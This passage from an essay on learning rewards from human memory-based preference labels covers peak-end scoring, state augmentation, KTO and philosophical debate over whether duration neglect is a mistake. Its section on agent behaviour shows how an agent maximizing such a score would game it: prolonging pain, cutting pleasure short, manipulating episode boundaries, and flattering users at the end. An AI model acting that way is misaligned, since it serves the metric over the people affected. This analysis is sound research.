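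D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that this is a general problem in training language models. They describe preference collection as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine their answers, then use those answers to determine what a model may do. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and filter out or merge their disagreements, so the data reflect a narrow set of values.

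D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current methods, judged as surveys, fall short of established standards, including construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to). "Which do you prefer?" is a poor question by this standard if the designer wants to know about total discomfort, because people may also report which memory they like better. "Which involved more discomfort in total?" is clearer, although the students' answers in the cold-water study show that people can still get it wrong.

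Leaving the instructions vague would not make the labels neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted. Clear instructions are also risky, because everyone receives the same ones. If it is wrong to count every moment equally, all the labellers who are trained to do so will make the same error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises a similar worry about stressful working conditions that labellers share.

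The right to refuse a rule also belongs to the labeller, who may not be the person affected. An onlooker can object to a rule about cold water that the bather may never see. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure about the use of human feedback is too limited for outsiders to judge whose values the systems reflect. Publishing the instructions would let more people object to them. Designers could also let labellers reject a rule, and keep those answers instead of discarding them.

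A designer could also ask both questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels for different judgment models, because each can contain information that the other lacks. For Short and Long, one set could record which trial people think involved more total discomfort, and the other which they would rather repeat. The designer would still have to decide which answer the agent should act on, but would not have to treat a preference for Long as a mistake in adding up the discomfort.

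## Deferring by making the remembered score the goal

To build an agent that defers, the designer has to make the remembered score the training goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a sum of step rewards, and a peak-end score is not such a sum. Giving the agent a record of the worst moment so far solves this problem, but an agent that pursues the score can behave in ways few people would want.

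### Remembering the worst moment

Suppose a bather can finish a session either with one lukewarm step, worth −2, or with a cold step and then a dry one, worth −8 and 0. The table shows the peak-end score of the whole session, with w = ½ as before.

| What came before | Lukewarm finish | Cold-then-dry finish |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | −4 |
| One cold step | −5 | −4 |

The lukewarm finish is better for a bather who has just arrived, but worse for one who has already had a cold step. The second bather's worst moment is already −8, so another cold step does not make it worse, and only the ending affects the score. A reward that depends only on the current situation cannot produce this reversal, because it gives each finish the same total whatever came before. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a more general limit: in any finite environment, there is some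 way of dividing behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such reward can express.

The solution is to add one number, m, to the agent's description of its situation. It holds the value of the worst moment so far. On the first step, m equals that step's value. After every later step with value r, the agent updates it:

m ← min(m, r)

The agent receives no reward until the episode ends, when it receives

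w × m + (1 − w) × r

where r is now the value of the last step. In a pleasant episode, m tracks the best moment instead. The step values can come from the same fit to the labels that a correcting learner would use.

In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) proved that this kind of conversion works for any goal that depends on the sequence of rewards. In the worst case the agent has to store the entire sequence, but if the goal is the minimum reward, it needs to store only one extra number. Once the state includes that information, standard algorithms can find the best behaviour. In one test, Nägele and colleagues trained a simulated spacecraft to land while keeping its maximum speed low. It achieved a better trade-off between speed and its other goals than a craft trained with a penalty on its squared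 speed at every step.

Giving the agent no reward until the end can slow learning. The designer can instead reward each step with the change in the running score. The agent's state must then include the value of the previous step as well as m.

| Step | Value | Worst so far | Score so far | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Cold | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Cool | −4 | −8 | −6 | +2 |
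| Cool | −4 | −8 | −6 | 0 |
| Cold | −8 | −8 | −8 | −2 |

The rewards always add up to the score so far. *AETDICE* (2026), a method for pursuing several objectives at once, uses the same technique. The standard learner wrongly valued every cool step at +2. Here the agent receives +2 only when the water first turns cool, and loses it if the water turns cold, so it cannot gain by alternating between cold and cool, as an agent rewarded for relief could.

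Discounting would spoil the scheme because the agent could improve its result just by delaying the end of a bad episode. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 5%, a final score of −6 counts as about −5.1 after three steps but only −2.2 after twenty.

### What the extra memory costs

The larger state makes learning harder. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) points out that what an agent learns about a situation with one memory does not help it in the same situation with another memory, even though the environment works the same way in both. An agent that has learned how a tap behaves when m is −8 may have to learn it again when m is −4.

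*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies a related goal, in which an agent attempts a task several times and only the best attempt counts. The paper proves that an agent generally needs to take its history into account, that a compact addition to the state is enough to do this, and that learning the best behaviour takes more data than it does for an ordinary sum of rewards.

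The agent also has to keep track of the worst moment after training ends. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, note that an agent whose state includes past rewards still needs rewards once it has learned how to behave, unlike an ordinary agent. They suggest substituting a learned reward model, but such a model may predict only averages. If half of all bathers experience the cold as −12 and the other half as −4, the model may predict −8 for everyone, and the agent will store the wrong value for each bather's worst moment.

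Vamplew and Foale show with a small example that replacing true rewards with averages can change which behaviour is best. An agent with access to the true rewards scored 4 every time. With averages, the same plan scored 2 on average, while a safer plan would have scored 3. They therefore recommend training the agent on substitute rewards from the start if it will have to rely on them later.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, avoid enlarging the state by working backwards from the end. The worst moment from here on is the worse of the current step and the worst moment after it, so an agent can learn it much as it would learn a sum. This works for a goal such as making the worst moment as mild as possible, but not in general for the peak-end score, because the agent must choose how to continue from each situation without knowing the past. The bather's best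 way to continue depends on whether there has already been a cold step.

### Letting a network decide what to remember

A designer who doubts the peak-end formula can have a neural network learn how earlier steps affect the reward. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained networks on scores for whole trajectories. Their network processes the steps in order and updates a hidden state that serves as its memory. It gives each step a reward that depends on the step and the hidden state, and the rewards add up to the predicted score. The agent receives the hidden state along with the reward, just as it receives m in the simpler method.

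They tested this on five tasks in which the current situation does not determine the reward. In one, a treasure is worthless until the agent has collected a key. The squared error in the predicted scores was about 7.8 for a network without memory and 0.4 for their preferred design. Agents trained with that design performed nearly as well as agents that had the true rewards and the hidden information, and outperformed them on two tasks. The hidden state was only two numbers, which would also be enough to store the worst and latest moments.

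A computer program produced all the scores, so the experiment does not show how well the method would learn from people. Early and colleagues tested the method's tolerance for errors by swapping some of the scores at random. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before their preferred network did as badly as the network without memory did on clean data. But random swaps are easier to tolerate than a tendency that all labellers share.

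Early and colleagues mention the peak-end rule as one reason judgments might depend on history, and note that there are also rational reasons, such as the key. Their method puts both kinds of dependence into the agent's goal, so a designer who uses it on human scores defers to any peak-end effect the network has learned. *Preference Transformer*, by contrast, discards its learned weights before training the agent.

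### How the agent behaves

If the alternative is to stop at a painful moment, the deferring agent prolongs a painful episode to add a mild ending, however long the wait for that ending. Suppose the bather has had one cold step, and the agent can either stop now, for a score of −8, or carry on until cool water becomes available. Carrying on yields −6 whether the cool water arrives after one more cold step or a hundred.

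Once the worst moment has passed, the agent is also indifferent to any equal or lesser harm before the end. These two episodes have the same score:

| Episode | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8, −8, −8, −8, −4 | −36 | −7.2 | −6 |
| −8, 0, 0, 0, −4 | −12 | −2.4 | −6 |

In the second, the bather spends the three middle steps out of the water. The agent has no reason to prefer this, so it will leave the hand in the cold if taking it out uses a little energy and the designer has included even a tiny penalty for energy use. Tang and colleagues observed a similar indifference in practice when an agent trained to maximise its single best reward in a small grid ignored the costs of the steps along the way.

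Few people would call these two episodes equal. The average of the moments predicts people's judgments about as well as the peak and end do, and here the averages are far apart. The formula may therefore predict most labels well and still be badly wrong about the middle of an episode. Training makes this worse because the agent seeks out episodes that the formula scores highly, including ones unlike any that people have judged. In such cases the agent defers to the formula rather than to anyone's memory.

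A designer can break these ties by adding a small fraction of the sum to the goal. With a fraction of 0.05, the first episode scores −7.8 and the second −6.6, so the agent takes the hand out of the water. The agent still prefers Long, which scores −7, to Short, which scores −8.8, and it would for any fraction below one half. This is a compromise between deferring and correcting, and the designer has to choose the fraction.

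An agent that controls when an episode ends can also raise the score by prolonging a bad episode until a better moment arrives, or by cutting a good one short. For example, a pleasant step worth +8 followed by one worth +4 scores 6, while stopping after the first step scores 8, so the agent ends the episode while the person is still enjoying it.

The agent can raise the score further if it decides what counts as one episode and maximises the total over a day. Ten cold steps score −8 as a single episode but −80 as ten separate ones. Ten pleasant steps worth +4 each score 4 as a single episode and 40 as ten. The agent will therefore combine painful experiences into one episode and split pleasant ones into several, even if every moment feels the same. Fixing each episode's boundaries and length in advance would prevent this, but that is difficult for interactions such as conversations, which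 either side can continue.

### The end of a clip

Even if the agent can't move the episode boundaries, the labels may come from episodes with the wrong boundaries. Labellers usually compare clips, but the agent maximises its reward over a whole trajectory, as Yu and colleagues describe. Unlike summed rewards, the peak-end scores of the clips don't add up to the score of the trajectory.

For example, the clips (−8, −4) and (−6, −6) both score −6. If the same mild clip (−2, −2) follows each of them, the first trajectory scores −5 and the second −4. A learner given only the clip scores could not determine which trajectory was better. It has to estimate the value of each step and then calculate the score of the whole trajectory, so any error in the step values carries over into that score.

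Suppose labellers ignore the last frame of a clip because the clip was cut there arbitrarily, and judge by the worst moment alone. They will choose "cold, cool" and "cold, cold" equally often. A learner with w fixed at ½ will assign cool water the same unpleasantness as cold water, so the agent will gain no reward from warming it. A learner that also estimates w may give endings no weight. That might be right for the clips but wrong for complete episodes, where people know the experience is over.

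Clips also leave open which ending the agent should improve. A robot that helps someone all day could improve the end of a task, a visit or the day. Miron-Shatz's study suggests that improving the end of the day might be pointless, since people ignored how their day had ended when they judged it. Labels on complete episodes are therefore much better suited to deferring, provided that the episodes end where the people in them think they do.

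### When the past changes what is best next

The reversal between the lukewarm and the cold finish also violates a formal condition for ordinary rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that an agent can pursue a goal by maximising a Markov reward (one that depends only on its latest experience) if and only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms.

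The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty:

- **Completeness.** Any two prospects can be compared, even if the result is indifference.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when everything else is equal.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

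An agent that maximises its expected peak-end score satisfies all four, since it gives every complete episode a number and compares averages of those numbers.

It violates the fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which can shrink the difference but not reverse it. For the new bather, the cold finish is 2 worse than the lukewarm one, but after a cold step it is 1 better.

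Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state can resolve a similar violation by an agent that dislikes variable rewards. Adding m does so here. The agent can then pursue the score consistently, but it still treats people in the same situation differently because of what happened to them earlier. Someone who has already suffered badly gets less protection from further suffering than someone who has not.

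Kahneman and colleagues rule this out with one of their axioms for total utility, which requires that replacing part of an experience with something better always improves the whole. They accept that the past can affect how the present feels. A strenuous walk, for example, is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. But they argue that the measure of each moment should already include such effects. On this view, if a second cold step really feels less unpleasant than the first, its value should be higher than −8. If it feels just as bad, the earlier step gives the agent no reason to ignore it.

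### The case for deferring

The main argument for deferring is that people act on their memories. Kahneman and colleagues write that the only utility people can learn to maximise through experience "is the utility that they remember". If an exoskeleton minimises discomfort but its users remember it as unpleasant, they may stop wearing it.

In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) tested this outside the laboratory. They asked 41 students to predict how much they would enjoy their spring break. During the trip, a handheld computer prompted the students seven times a day to report how they felt. The students rated the trip from memory a few days after returning and again about four weeks after the break. A week after that, they said whether they would take the same trip again.

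In an analysis that included all three kinds of rating, only remembered experience directly predicted the wish to repeat the trip. The live ratings were closely related to the memories but did not improve the prediction, even though they were more reliable. Each live rating was an average of dozens of reports. Wirtz and colleagues conclude that live ratings may be better for estimating what an experience was like, but that memories may better predict what people will choose.

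The study is better evidence for deferring to memories than for the peak-end formula, which it did not test. The students remembered both more pleasant and more unpleasant feelings than they had reported during the trip. Their expectations also tended to affect their memories, beyond the effect of what they had experienced. An agent that maximised the ratings people actually gave might therefore raise their expectations instead of improving the trip. The study also measured only what students said they wanted and did not check whether they went again.

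Hsu and colleagues describe similar evidence from experiments by Finn and Miele, in which people more often chose to repeat a longer demanding task with an easier beginning or ending than a shorter one without it. The peak-end rule does not readily explain the effect of an easier beginning, because it gives beginnings no special weight. For exercise, the review *Affective Determinants of Physical Activity* finds the theoretical case that memory motivates people compelling but the data limited. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* notes that researchers have tested remembered feelings less than related influences on health behaviour.

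Willingness to repeat something can be valuable in itself, as when researchers prolonged colonoscopies in the hope that patients would return for future ones. But predicting what people will repeat is different from finding what is good for them. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) models someone who repeatedly chooses between two options and remembers only the best experience of each. Trying an option again can raise its remembered best but never lower it, so early luck can make one option increasingly attractive. Under some conditions the person ends up always choosing the option that is worse on average. Choosing more randomly can help, because it gives the person more experience of the other option.

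A second argument for deferring is that the learner needs fewer assumptions about what is good for people. It doesn't have to assume that every moment counts equally. It can also choose between painful episodes of different lengths without a zero point, which correction needs but doesn't have.

The designer can also check the result by asking people to rate complete episodes and comparing their ratings with the predicted scores. If people rate the two five-step episodes differently, the formula is wrong and the designer can replace it. Ratings given afterwards cannot check a correction this way.

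Deferring still requires the designer to make some judgments about what matters, including choosing the remembered score as the goal and deciding when to ask for it. The timing can affect the answer. In the virtual reality experiment by Strijbosch and colleagues, the best predictor of the students' ratings changed within a week.

### Comparison with KTO

Language model developers already use a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It builds in a pattern from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies the method to image generators, explains that in this theory people value an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as their current wealth, rather than by its absolute size.

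KTO needs only a label that marks each response as desirable or undesirable, not a comparison between two responses. *MR-Align* (2025) gives the reward that the method assigns to a response:

reward = log(probability under the current model / probability under the original model)

If training has doubled the probability of a response, the response's reward is log 2, or about 0.69. KTO compares this reward with a reference point based on how far the model has moved on average. It then converts the difference into a value that levels off as gains or losses grow, and trains the model to increase that value. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did as well as or better than methods that use comparisons, although its labels contain less information. They suggest that such methods work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making.

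This resembles deferring, since KTO builds a human pattern into the training goal instead of removing it from the labels. But prospect theory, as KTO uses it, concerns gains and losses rather than how people combine moments over time, so the results are not evidence for a peak-end goal. The pattern also has a more limited role in KTO, since *MR-Align* uses the method to make models more factual, an aim unrelated to satisfying a human bias.

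KTO's value function changes how strongly each label affects the model, but training still makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. A peak-end goal, however, can reverse which of two outcomes the agent pursues, as it does with Short and Long, so it needs a justification beyond good results in training.

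## Whether peak-end judgments are mistakes

Preferring to repeat the longer cold-water trial is a mistake only if it falls short of some standard. The best-developed standard is total utility, the sum of how every moment feels. The peak-end rule combines three tendencies. By this standard, ignoring an episode's length is hard to defend, favouring a good ending is sometimes reasonable, and giving extra weight to the worst moment may not be an error.

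### The axioms for total utility

Kahneman and colleagues derive total utility from rules for ranking records of experience. A record gives the instant utility of every moment in an episode, with zero for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They propose three axioms:

- Neutral time: adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its total utility.
- Better moments: making a moment feel better never lowers the total utility of the episode.
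- Better parts: replacing part of an episode with something of higher total utility raises the total for the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Their Theorem 1 states that these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that converts it into a value. Neutral moments have a value of 0, and the value never falls as a moment feels better, but the axioms don't otherwise restrict v. For an episode made of equal steps, the integral is the sum of the steps' values.

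The theorem shows that the values of moments add up, but not that a moment rated −8 is exactly twice as bad as one rated −4. For that, Kahneman and colleagues need another axiom, under which two episodes keep their ranking if both improve by the same amount for the same length of time. This makes v linear, so total utility is the plain sum of the ratings, as in the Short and Long example.

One corollary is that total utility depends only on how long a person spends at each level of pleasure or pain, regardless of order, so "cold, cool" is exactly as bad as "cool, cold". The other is temporal monotonicity, which rules out preferring Long to Short. By the neutral-time axiom, adding a neutral step to Short leaves its total utility unchanged. Making that step unpleasant turns the episode into Long, and by the better-moments axiom this cannot be an improvement.

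The proof doesn't use the better-parts axiom, which is needed to show that order is irrelevant. Someone who thinks order matters can therefore still be committed to the conclusion that Long is no better than Short.

The peak-end rule conflicts with the neutral-time axiom. Adding a dry step to Short improves its score from −8 to −4, although the two cold steps feel the same. Saying that the dry step comes as a relief doesn't remove the conflict, because its instant utility would then be above zero and the axiom wouldn't apply to it.

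Kahneman and colleagues suggest two ways to understand the theory. One is that looking back on an episode has standards of correctness, as speaking grammatically and reasoning deductively do, so people can do it badly. The other is that total utility is what a benevolent planner would maximise. A designer could adopt the planner's goal without believing that labellers have made any error.

On either understanding, the axioms specify how to add up experience, but whether experience is what matters depends on the separate value judgment mentioned earlier. Kahneman and colleagues say that the set of cases where experience is what matters is "certainly not empty", but they don't say how to recognise one.

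### Choosing with both records in view

People seem to accept temporal monotonicity when they can see that it applies. Kahneman and colleagues report that in unpublished experiments, people choosing between hypothetical records of a short and a long trial almost always picked the one with less pain. But Varey and Kahneman found in 1992 that most people follow the peak-end rule when they judge such records one at a time. A direct comparison makes it obvious that the longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one and more.

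This is the best evidence that the cold-water students failed to meet a standard they would themselves accept. Fredrickson and Kahneman write that temporal monotonicity "has the force of a logical principle", and most people seem to agree, judging by their choices between records.

Interviews with the students also count against some charitable explanations of their choices. The students were not trying to prove they could endure more pain, and all of them took their hands out as soon as the experimenter allowed it. None described the end of the longer trial as pleasant. The longer trial did not leave them feeling better afterwards either, since the relief was stronger after the shorter one. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the students simply decided which of the two memories they disliked less.

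Still, a record of discomfort shows only discomfort. People who choose between two records judge that less discomfort is better when they know of no other difference. A student who chooses from memory may care about something the record leaves out, such as how the experience will feel to look back on. Given the experiments, anyone who defends choosing Long has the burden of proof, but the experiments don't settle whether that choice is a mistake.

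### Three tendencies in one formula

The peak-end rule differs from a plain sum in three ways, and a different pair of episodes isolates each one. The scores below give the peak and the end equal weight.

| Tendency | First episode | Second episode | Sums | Peak-end scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglecting length | −8, −8 | −8, −8, −8, −8 | −16 and −32 | −8 and −8 |
| Favouring good endings | −4, −8 | −8, −4 | −12 and −12 | −8 and −6 |
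| Stressing the peak | −4, −8, −4 | −6, −6, −4 | −16 and −16 | −6 and −5 |

In the top row, the second episode has twice as much pain as the first, but the peak-end rule scores them the same. In the other two rows, the sums are equal, but the rule scores the episodes differently. Neglecting length leaves out some of the pain, while the other two tendencies give some moments more weight than others.

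People prefer Long to Short mainly because they neglect length, as the earlier comparison with averaging showed. The preference is therefore weaker evidence that people overrate endings than philosophers who discuss it usually assume.

Kahneman and colleagues say that everyone agrees an episode's length matters once their attention turns to it. They also describe how neglecting length can lead people to misjudge episodes that mix pleasure and pain. An hour of pleasure followed by ten hours of discomfort is good overall only if the pleasure is, on average, more than ten times as intense as the discomfort. Someone who neglects length could judge the episode good even if the pleasure was only somewhat more intense. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

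A possible defence of peak-end judgments is that an animal may need to remember how dangerous a place is more than how long it suffered there. Rats that have received repeated electric shocks show more fear if the shocks were stronger, but not if they were longer. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) draws on pain science to argue that peak-end preferences need not be irrational, and speculates about biological reasons for them.

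But as Kahneman and colleagues point out, a system that helps animals survive need not minimize their pain. The students were in no danger from the water, and they were choosing which trial to repeat. A memory suited to avoiding danger can still lead to a poor choice between the trials.

### Peaks and the pain scale

The tie in the bottom row of the table depends on assuming that equal differences between the numbers represent equal differences in well-being. Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, argues that this assumption is unjustified and that the case against giving extra weight to peaks fails without it.

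The colonoscopy patients rated their pain from 0 ("no pain at all") to 10 ("intolerable pain"). A scratch on the finger hurts, so a patient should rate it at least 1, but agony is much worse than ten scratches. The steps near the top of the scale must therefore cover more pain than those near the bottom. Untrained people rating loudness also tend to use a scale closer to logarithmic, on which each extra point multiplies the quantity instead of adding a fixed amount.

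Wodak examines the published records of two patients, A and B, and adds an invented patient, C, whose record resembles A's but reaches a higher peak of pain.

| Patient | Minutes | Peak | Last rating | Sum of ratings | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 7 | 27 | 7.5 |
| B | 24 | 8 | 1 | 68 | 4.5 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 6 | 27 | 7.5 |

B suffered more than A however the scale works. With each patient's minutes ordered from worst to mildest, B's worst minute is as bad as A's worst, B's next worst is as bad as A's next worst, and so on, and B has 16 minutes left over. The peak-end rule ranks A's procedure as worse, so its ranking is wrong if the order of the minutes doesn't matter.

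Comparing B with C is different, because C had a minute at 9 and B never went above 8. If the points are equal steps, B suffered far more. If each point means ten times as much pain as the one below, C's minute at 9 was as bad as ten minutes at 8, and C suffered more. With these records, C suffered more as long as each extra point multiplies the pain by at least about 2.1. Someone who judges C's procedure worse because of its peak may therefore be right.

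Wodak thinks the case against favouring endings survives, and illustrates this with earthquakes. One region has earthquakes of magnitude 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and another has the same ones without the last. Even someone who doesn't know that the Richter scale is logarithmic can see that the first region's earthquakes released more energy. Anyone who thought otherwise because the first list ends on a smaller number would be mistaken. Long and Short have the same structure, so preferring Long is a mistake about the amount of pain, whatever scale is used. However, averaging the magnitudes would lead to the same mistake, so the example counts against neglecting length at least as much as against favouring endings.

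Wodak's argument is compatible with the axioms, since Theorem 1 allows v to be as steep as necessary. Problems arise when researchers add up raw ratings without finding out the shape of v. Kahneman proposed in 1999 that people could calibrate the scale by judging how long a milder pain must last to be as bad as a short, severe one, but he described this as a theoretical possibility, not a practical procedure. In another method, people squeeze a hand grip and adjust the loudness of a tone to match phrases such as "very intense". Clinicians rarely use this method because it is slow and tedious.

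A designer who wants to correct peak-end labels could ask people for the same kind of trade-off, as long as they see the durations side by side. Otherwise their answers might reflect the duration neglect the designer is trying to remove.

A steep scale cannot justify the whole peak-end rule. On any scale that Theorem 1 allows, two minutes of pain at 9 are twice as bad as one minute, but the peak-end rule counts the 9 only once, however long it lasts. Wodak's argument therefore supports giving severe pain heavy weight for every minute it lasts. The resulting curvature in the scale can look like peak weighting in labels, and a designer who removed it could make an agent too willing to accept brief agony.

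### Endings and the shape of a life

Philosophers have long disputed whether the order of events matters to how well a life goes. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) asks readers to compare two lives. One begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Even if both contain the same total of momentary well-being, most people would think the improving life is better.

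Velleman argues that this is because of how the events in a life are related, not because later moments count for more. A politician who knew nothing else about the future would probably not care whether ten years of success came in their thirties or their fifties. But winning an election after years of struggle shows that the struggle was worthwhile, while winning the lottery and retiring only ends it. These lives differ even if the two outcomes feel equally good from day to day. Similarly, ten difficult years of marriage have a different meaning if the couple's relationship matures than if they divorce and each finds happiness elsewhere.

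If this is right, order sometimes matters, and the better-parts axiom fails for lives. Another work titled *Well-Being and Time* takes the opposite view, that a life is good if the good in it outweighs the bad, that no period is inherently less important than another, and that a life's story matters only when it affects experience.

Even Velleman's view does not support the peak-end rule. He argues that the value of a life cannot be calculated from amounts of momentary well-being, even if the calculation takes their order into account. The peak-end rule is a calculation of this kind, so it would give the election and the lottery win the same score if they felt the same.

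Weighting later moments more heavily, as the philosopher Michael Slote does for whole lives, also fails to make Long better than Short. Suppose the third step of an episode counts double because it comes late. Long then scores −8 − 8 − 8 = −24, compared with −16 for Short. The extra weight only makes the added pain count for more. Long can benefit only if the extra weight goes to whichever moment is last, so that adding a milder moment takes that weight away from a colder one. That principle is much stranger, and Velleman's examples don't support it.

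A minute in cold water also has hardly any story. The water becomes one degree warmer, which neither redeems the earlier pain nor gives it a purpose. Velleman allows that the value of a life spent entirely semiconscious and inactive would be the sum of its moments, because it would have virtually no narrative structure. The cold-water trials seem much closer to that life than to a political career.

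In some episodes that an agent might influence, the ending changes what the earlier effort was for. A patient learning to walk with an exoskeleton may struggle for most of a session and then manage a first unaided step. A user may spend ten frustrating minutes with a chatbot and finally understand a proof because of their earlier mistakes. A labeller who gives these endings extra weight may be judging well. But a chatbot that ended an equally frustrating conversation with a compliment would get a similar but undeserved peak-end score.

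The argument about the value of a life does not apply to clips of robots, where nobody's well-being is at stake. A labeller may still have good reason to favour a clip that ends well, but the reason concerns what the robot will do next.

Velleman's argument also doesn't justify an agent in disregarding pain to make someone's life a better story. Velleman holds that a person's interests at each moment have their own authority, which their interest in their life as a whole does not automatically override.

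### Memories as further experience

A better memory may be worth some pain because remembering is also an experience. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by treating a safari and the later evenings of slides and stories as a single outcome. Adding up a person's pain only until the hand leaves the water omits any later moments when the person winces at the memory.

The running example gives a rough idea of when this would justify choosing Long. Suppose each step lasts 30 seconds, like the extra stretch in the experiment, and recalling an episode feels as bad as a fraction f of its remembered score. Long adds 4 units of discomfort, but its remembered score is better by 2, so each half-minute spent recalling Long instead of Short is better by 2f. The better memory therefore makes up for the extra discomfort after 2/f half-minutes of recall, or 1/f minutes.

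If remembering the cold-water trial is a tenth as intense as the score indicates, the student has to think about it for ten minutes before Long becomes the better choice. If remembering it is a hundredth as intense, the student has to think about it for 100 minutes, which few people would do.

Frightening medical procedures are more likely to pass this test. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) describes still doubling up in fear at the memory of a painful colonoscopy from student days. If a milder final minute could prevent decades of such moments, it would be worth adding. But the benefit has to last, and in the holiday research described earlier, the influence of the peak and end had disappeared after seven weeks.

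Read also distinguishes the judgment behind remembered utility from the pleasure or pain of remembering. The two can differ, since people may enjoy telling the story of a terrible journey or feel sad when they recall a happy time that is over. The argument for Long depends on how remembering feels, but labels measure the judgment. A designer who accepts the argument should therefore still correct the labels, by estimating how often people will recall an episode and how it will feel, and adding those later moments to the total.

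Elmore (2017) argues in the blog post *The remembering self needs to get real about the experiencing self* that the remembering self is just another experiencing self, with its own temptations. It occupies a moment of its own, although it is often presented as a wise judge that stands outside the moment. It can enjoy feeling virtuous or accomplished without having to do the work. People on their deathbeds who wish they had lived more admirably may simply want to feel proud now, even if that would have made their earlier selves worse off. Elmore concludes that the only way to settle the conflict between the two selves is to look for the greatest happiness across all moments, including moments of reflection.

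This conclusion assumes that happiness is what counts, which Velleman would deny. But Elmore's argument undermines the idea that later judgments deserve priority because they are impartial. The student who prefers Long makes that judgment after the cold water is over, and no longer has to endure any of the pain.

### Whether welfare is felt experience

Read mainly examines the value judgment that Kahneman and colleagues left unspecified. Read suggests that total utility can show one episode to be better than another only under two conditions. First, the measure must capture everything the person feels, not just the sensation the researcher asks about. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. Second, the episode must be independent of the rest of the person's life, meaning that it leaves every other experience unchanged. Read could not think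 of an episode that meets this second condition, and concludes that there may be very few suitable cases, or none.

These requirements seem too strict for a comparison between two similar episodes. Short and Long have the same setting, the same purpose and the same first minute, so most of their side effects cancel out. A designer needs only a good reason to think that any remaining differences matter less than the extra half-minute of pain. That is plausible for the cold-water trials, but much less so for two ways of teaching someone or two kinds of friendship.

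Read also uses the example of Vincent van Gogh to question whether experience is the right standard. Van Gogh, at least in legend, struggled all his life without reward. He might have preferred that life to a happier but unremarkable one, even if a perfect instrument had recorded less pleasure in it. Wodak notes that most philosophical criticism of Kahneman's work has targeted this theory of well-being rather than the arithmetic. Wodak's list includes Kelman's *Hedonic Psychology and the Ambiguities of "Welfare"* (2005) and Hausman's *Hedonism and welfare economics* (2010).

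The usual alternative in economics is to define welfare as getting what one wants. On that view, a student who knows that the longer trial contains more discomfort and still wants it is not making a mistake. This defense is weaker for many of the actual students, who may have preferred the longer trial because they falsely believed it had caused less discomfort.

A person can also reject hedonism and still think that the extra pain is wrong. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, considers a surgeon who has finished a painful procedure and could add a period of milder pain so that the patient remembers the procedure as less bad. Broome thinks the surgeon should stop, because pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever it comes in an episode or a life, and there should be as little of it as possible.

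Broome treats pleasure differently. Enjoyment is valuable because it is nice for the person who has it, so that person's own valuation should decide how much it counts. If a listener would rather a concert ended after its best piece, it should end there, even though the remaining music would have been pleasant. A reward learner that followed Broome's view would correct labels on painful episodes and defer to labels on pleasant ones. It would need to know which moments are painful, but peak-end labels do not reveal the zero point between pain and pleasure.

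Broome admits this asymmetry may not be coherent. It resembles the common belief that people have a duty not to create a child who would suffer but no duty to create one who would be happy, and Broome says the evidence is against anyone being able to work that belief out consistently. The concert example also leaves open when the listener's opinion counts. Someone enjoying the music may want it to continue and only later judge that a shorter concert would have been better.

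Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation and questions the intuition behind it. Beardman offers several other interpretations of the cold-water choices and argues that each makes a different value relevant to the ethical question. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, sees no serious ethical dilemma in the results, although they may challenge some everyday assumptions about pain.

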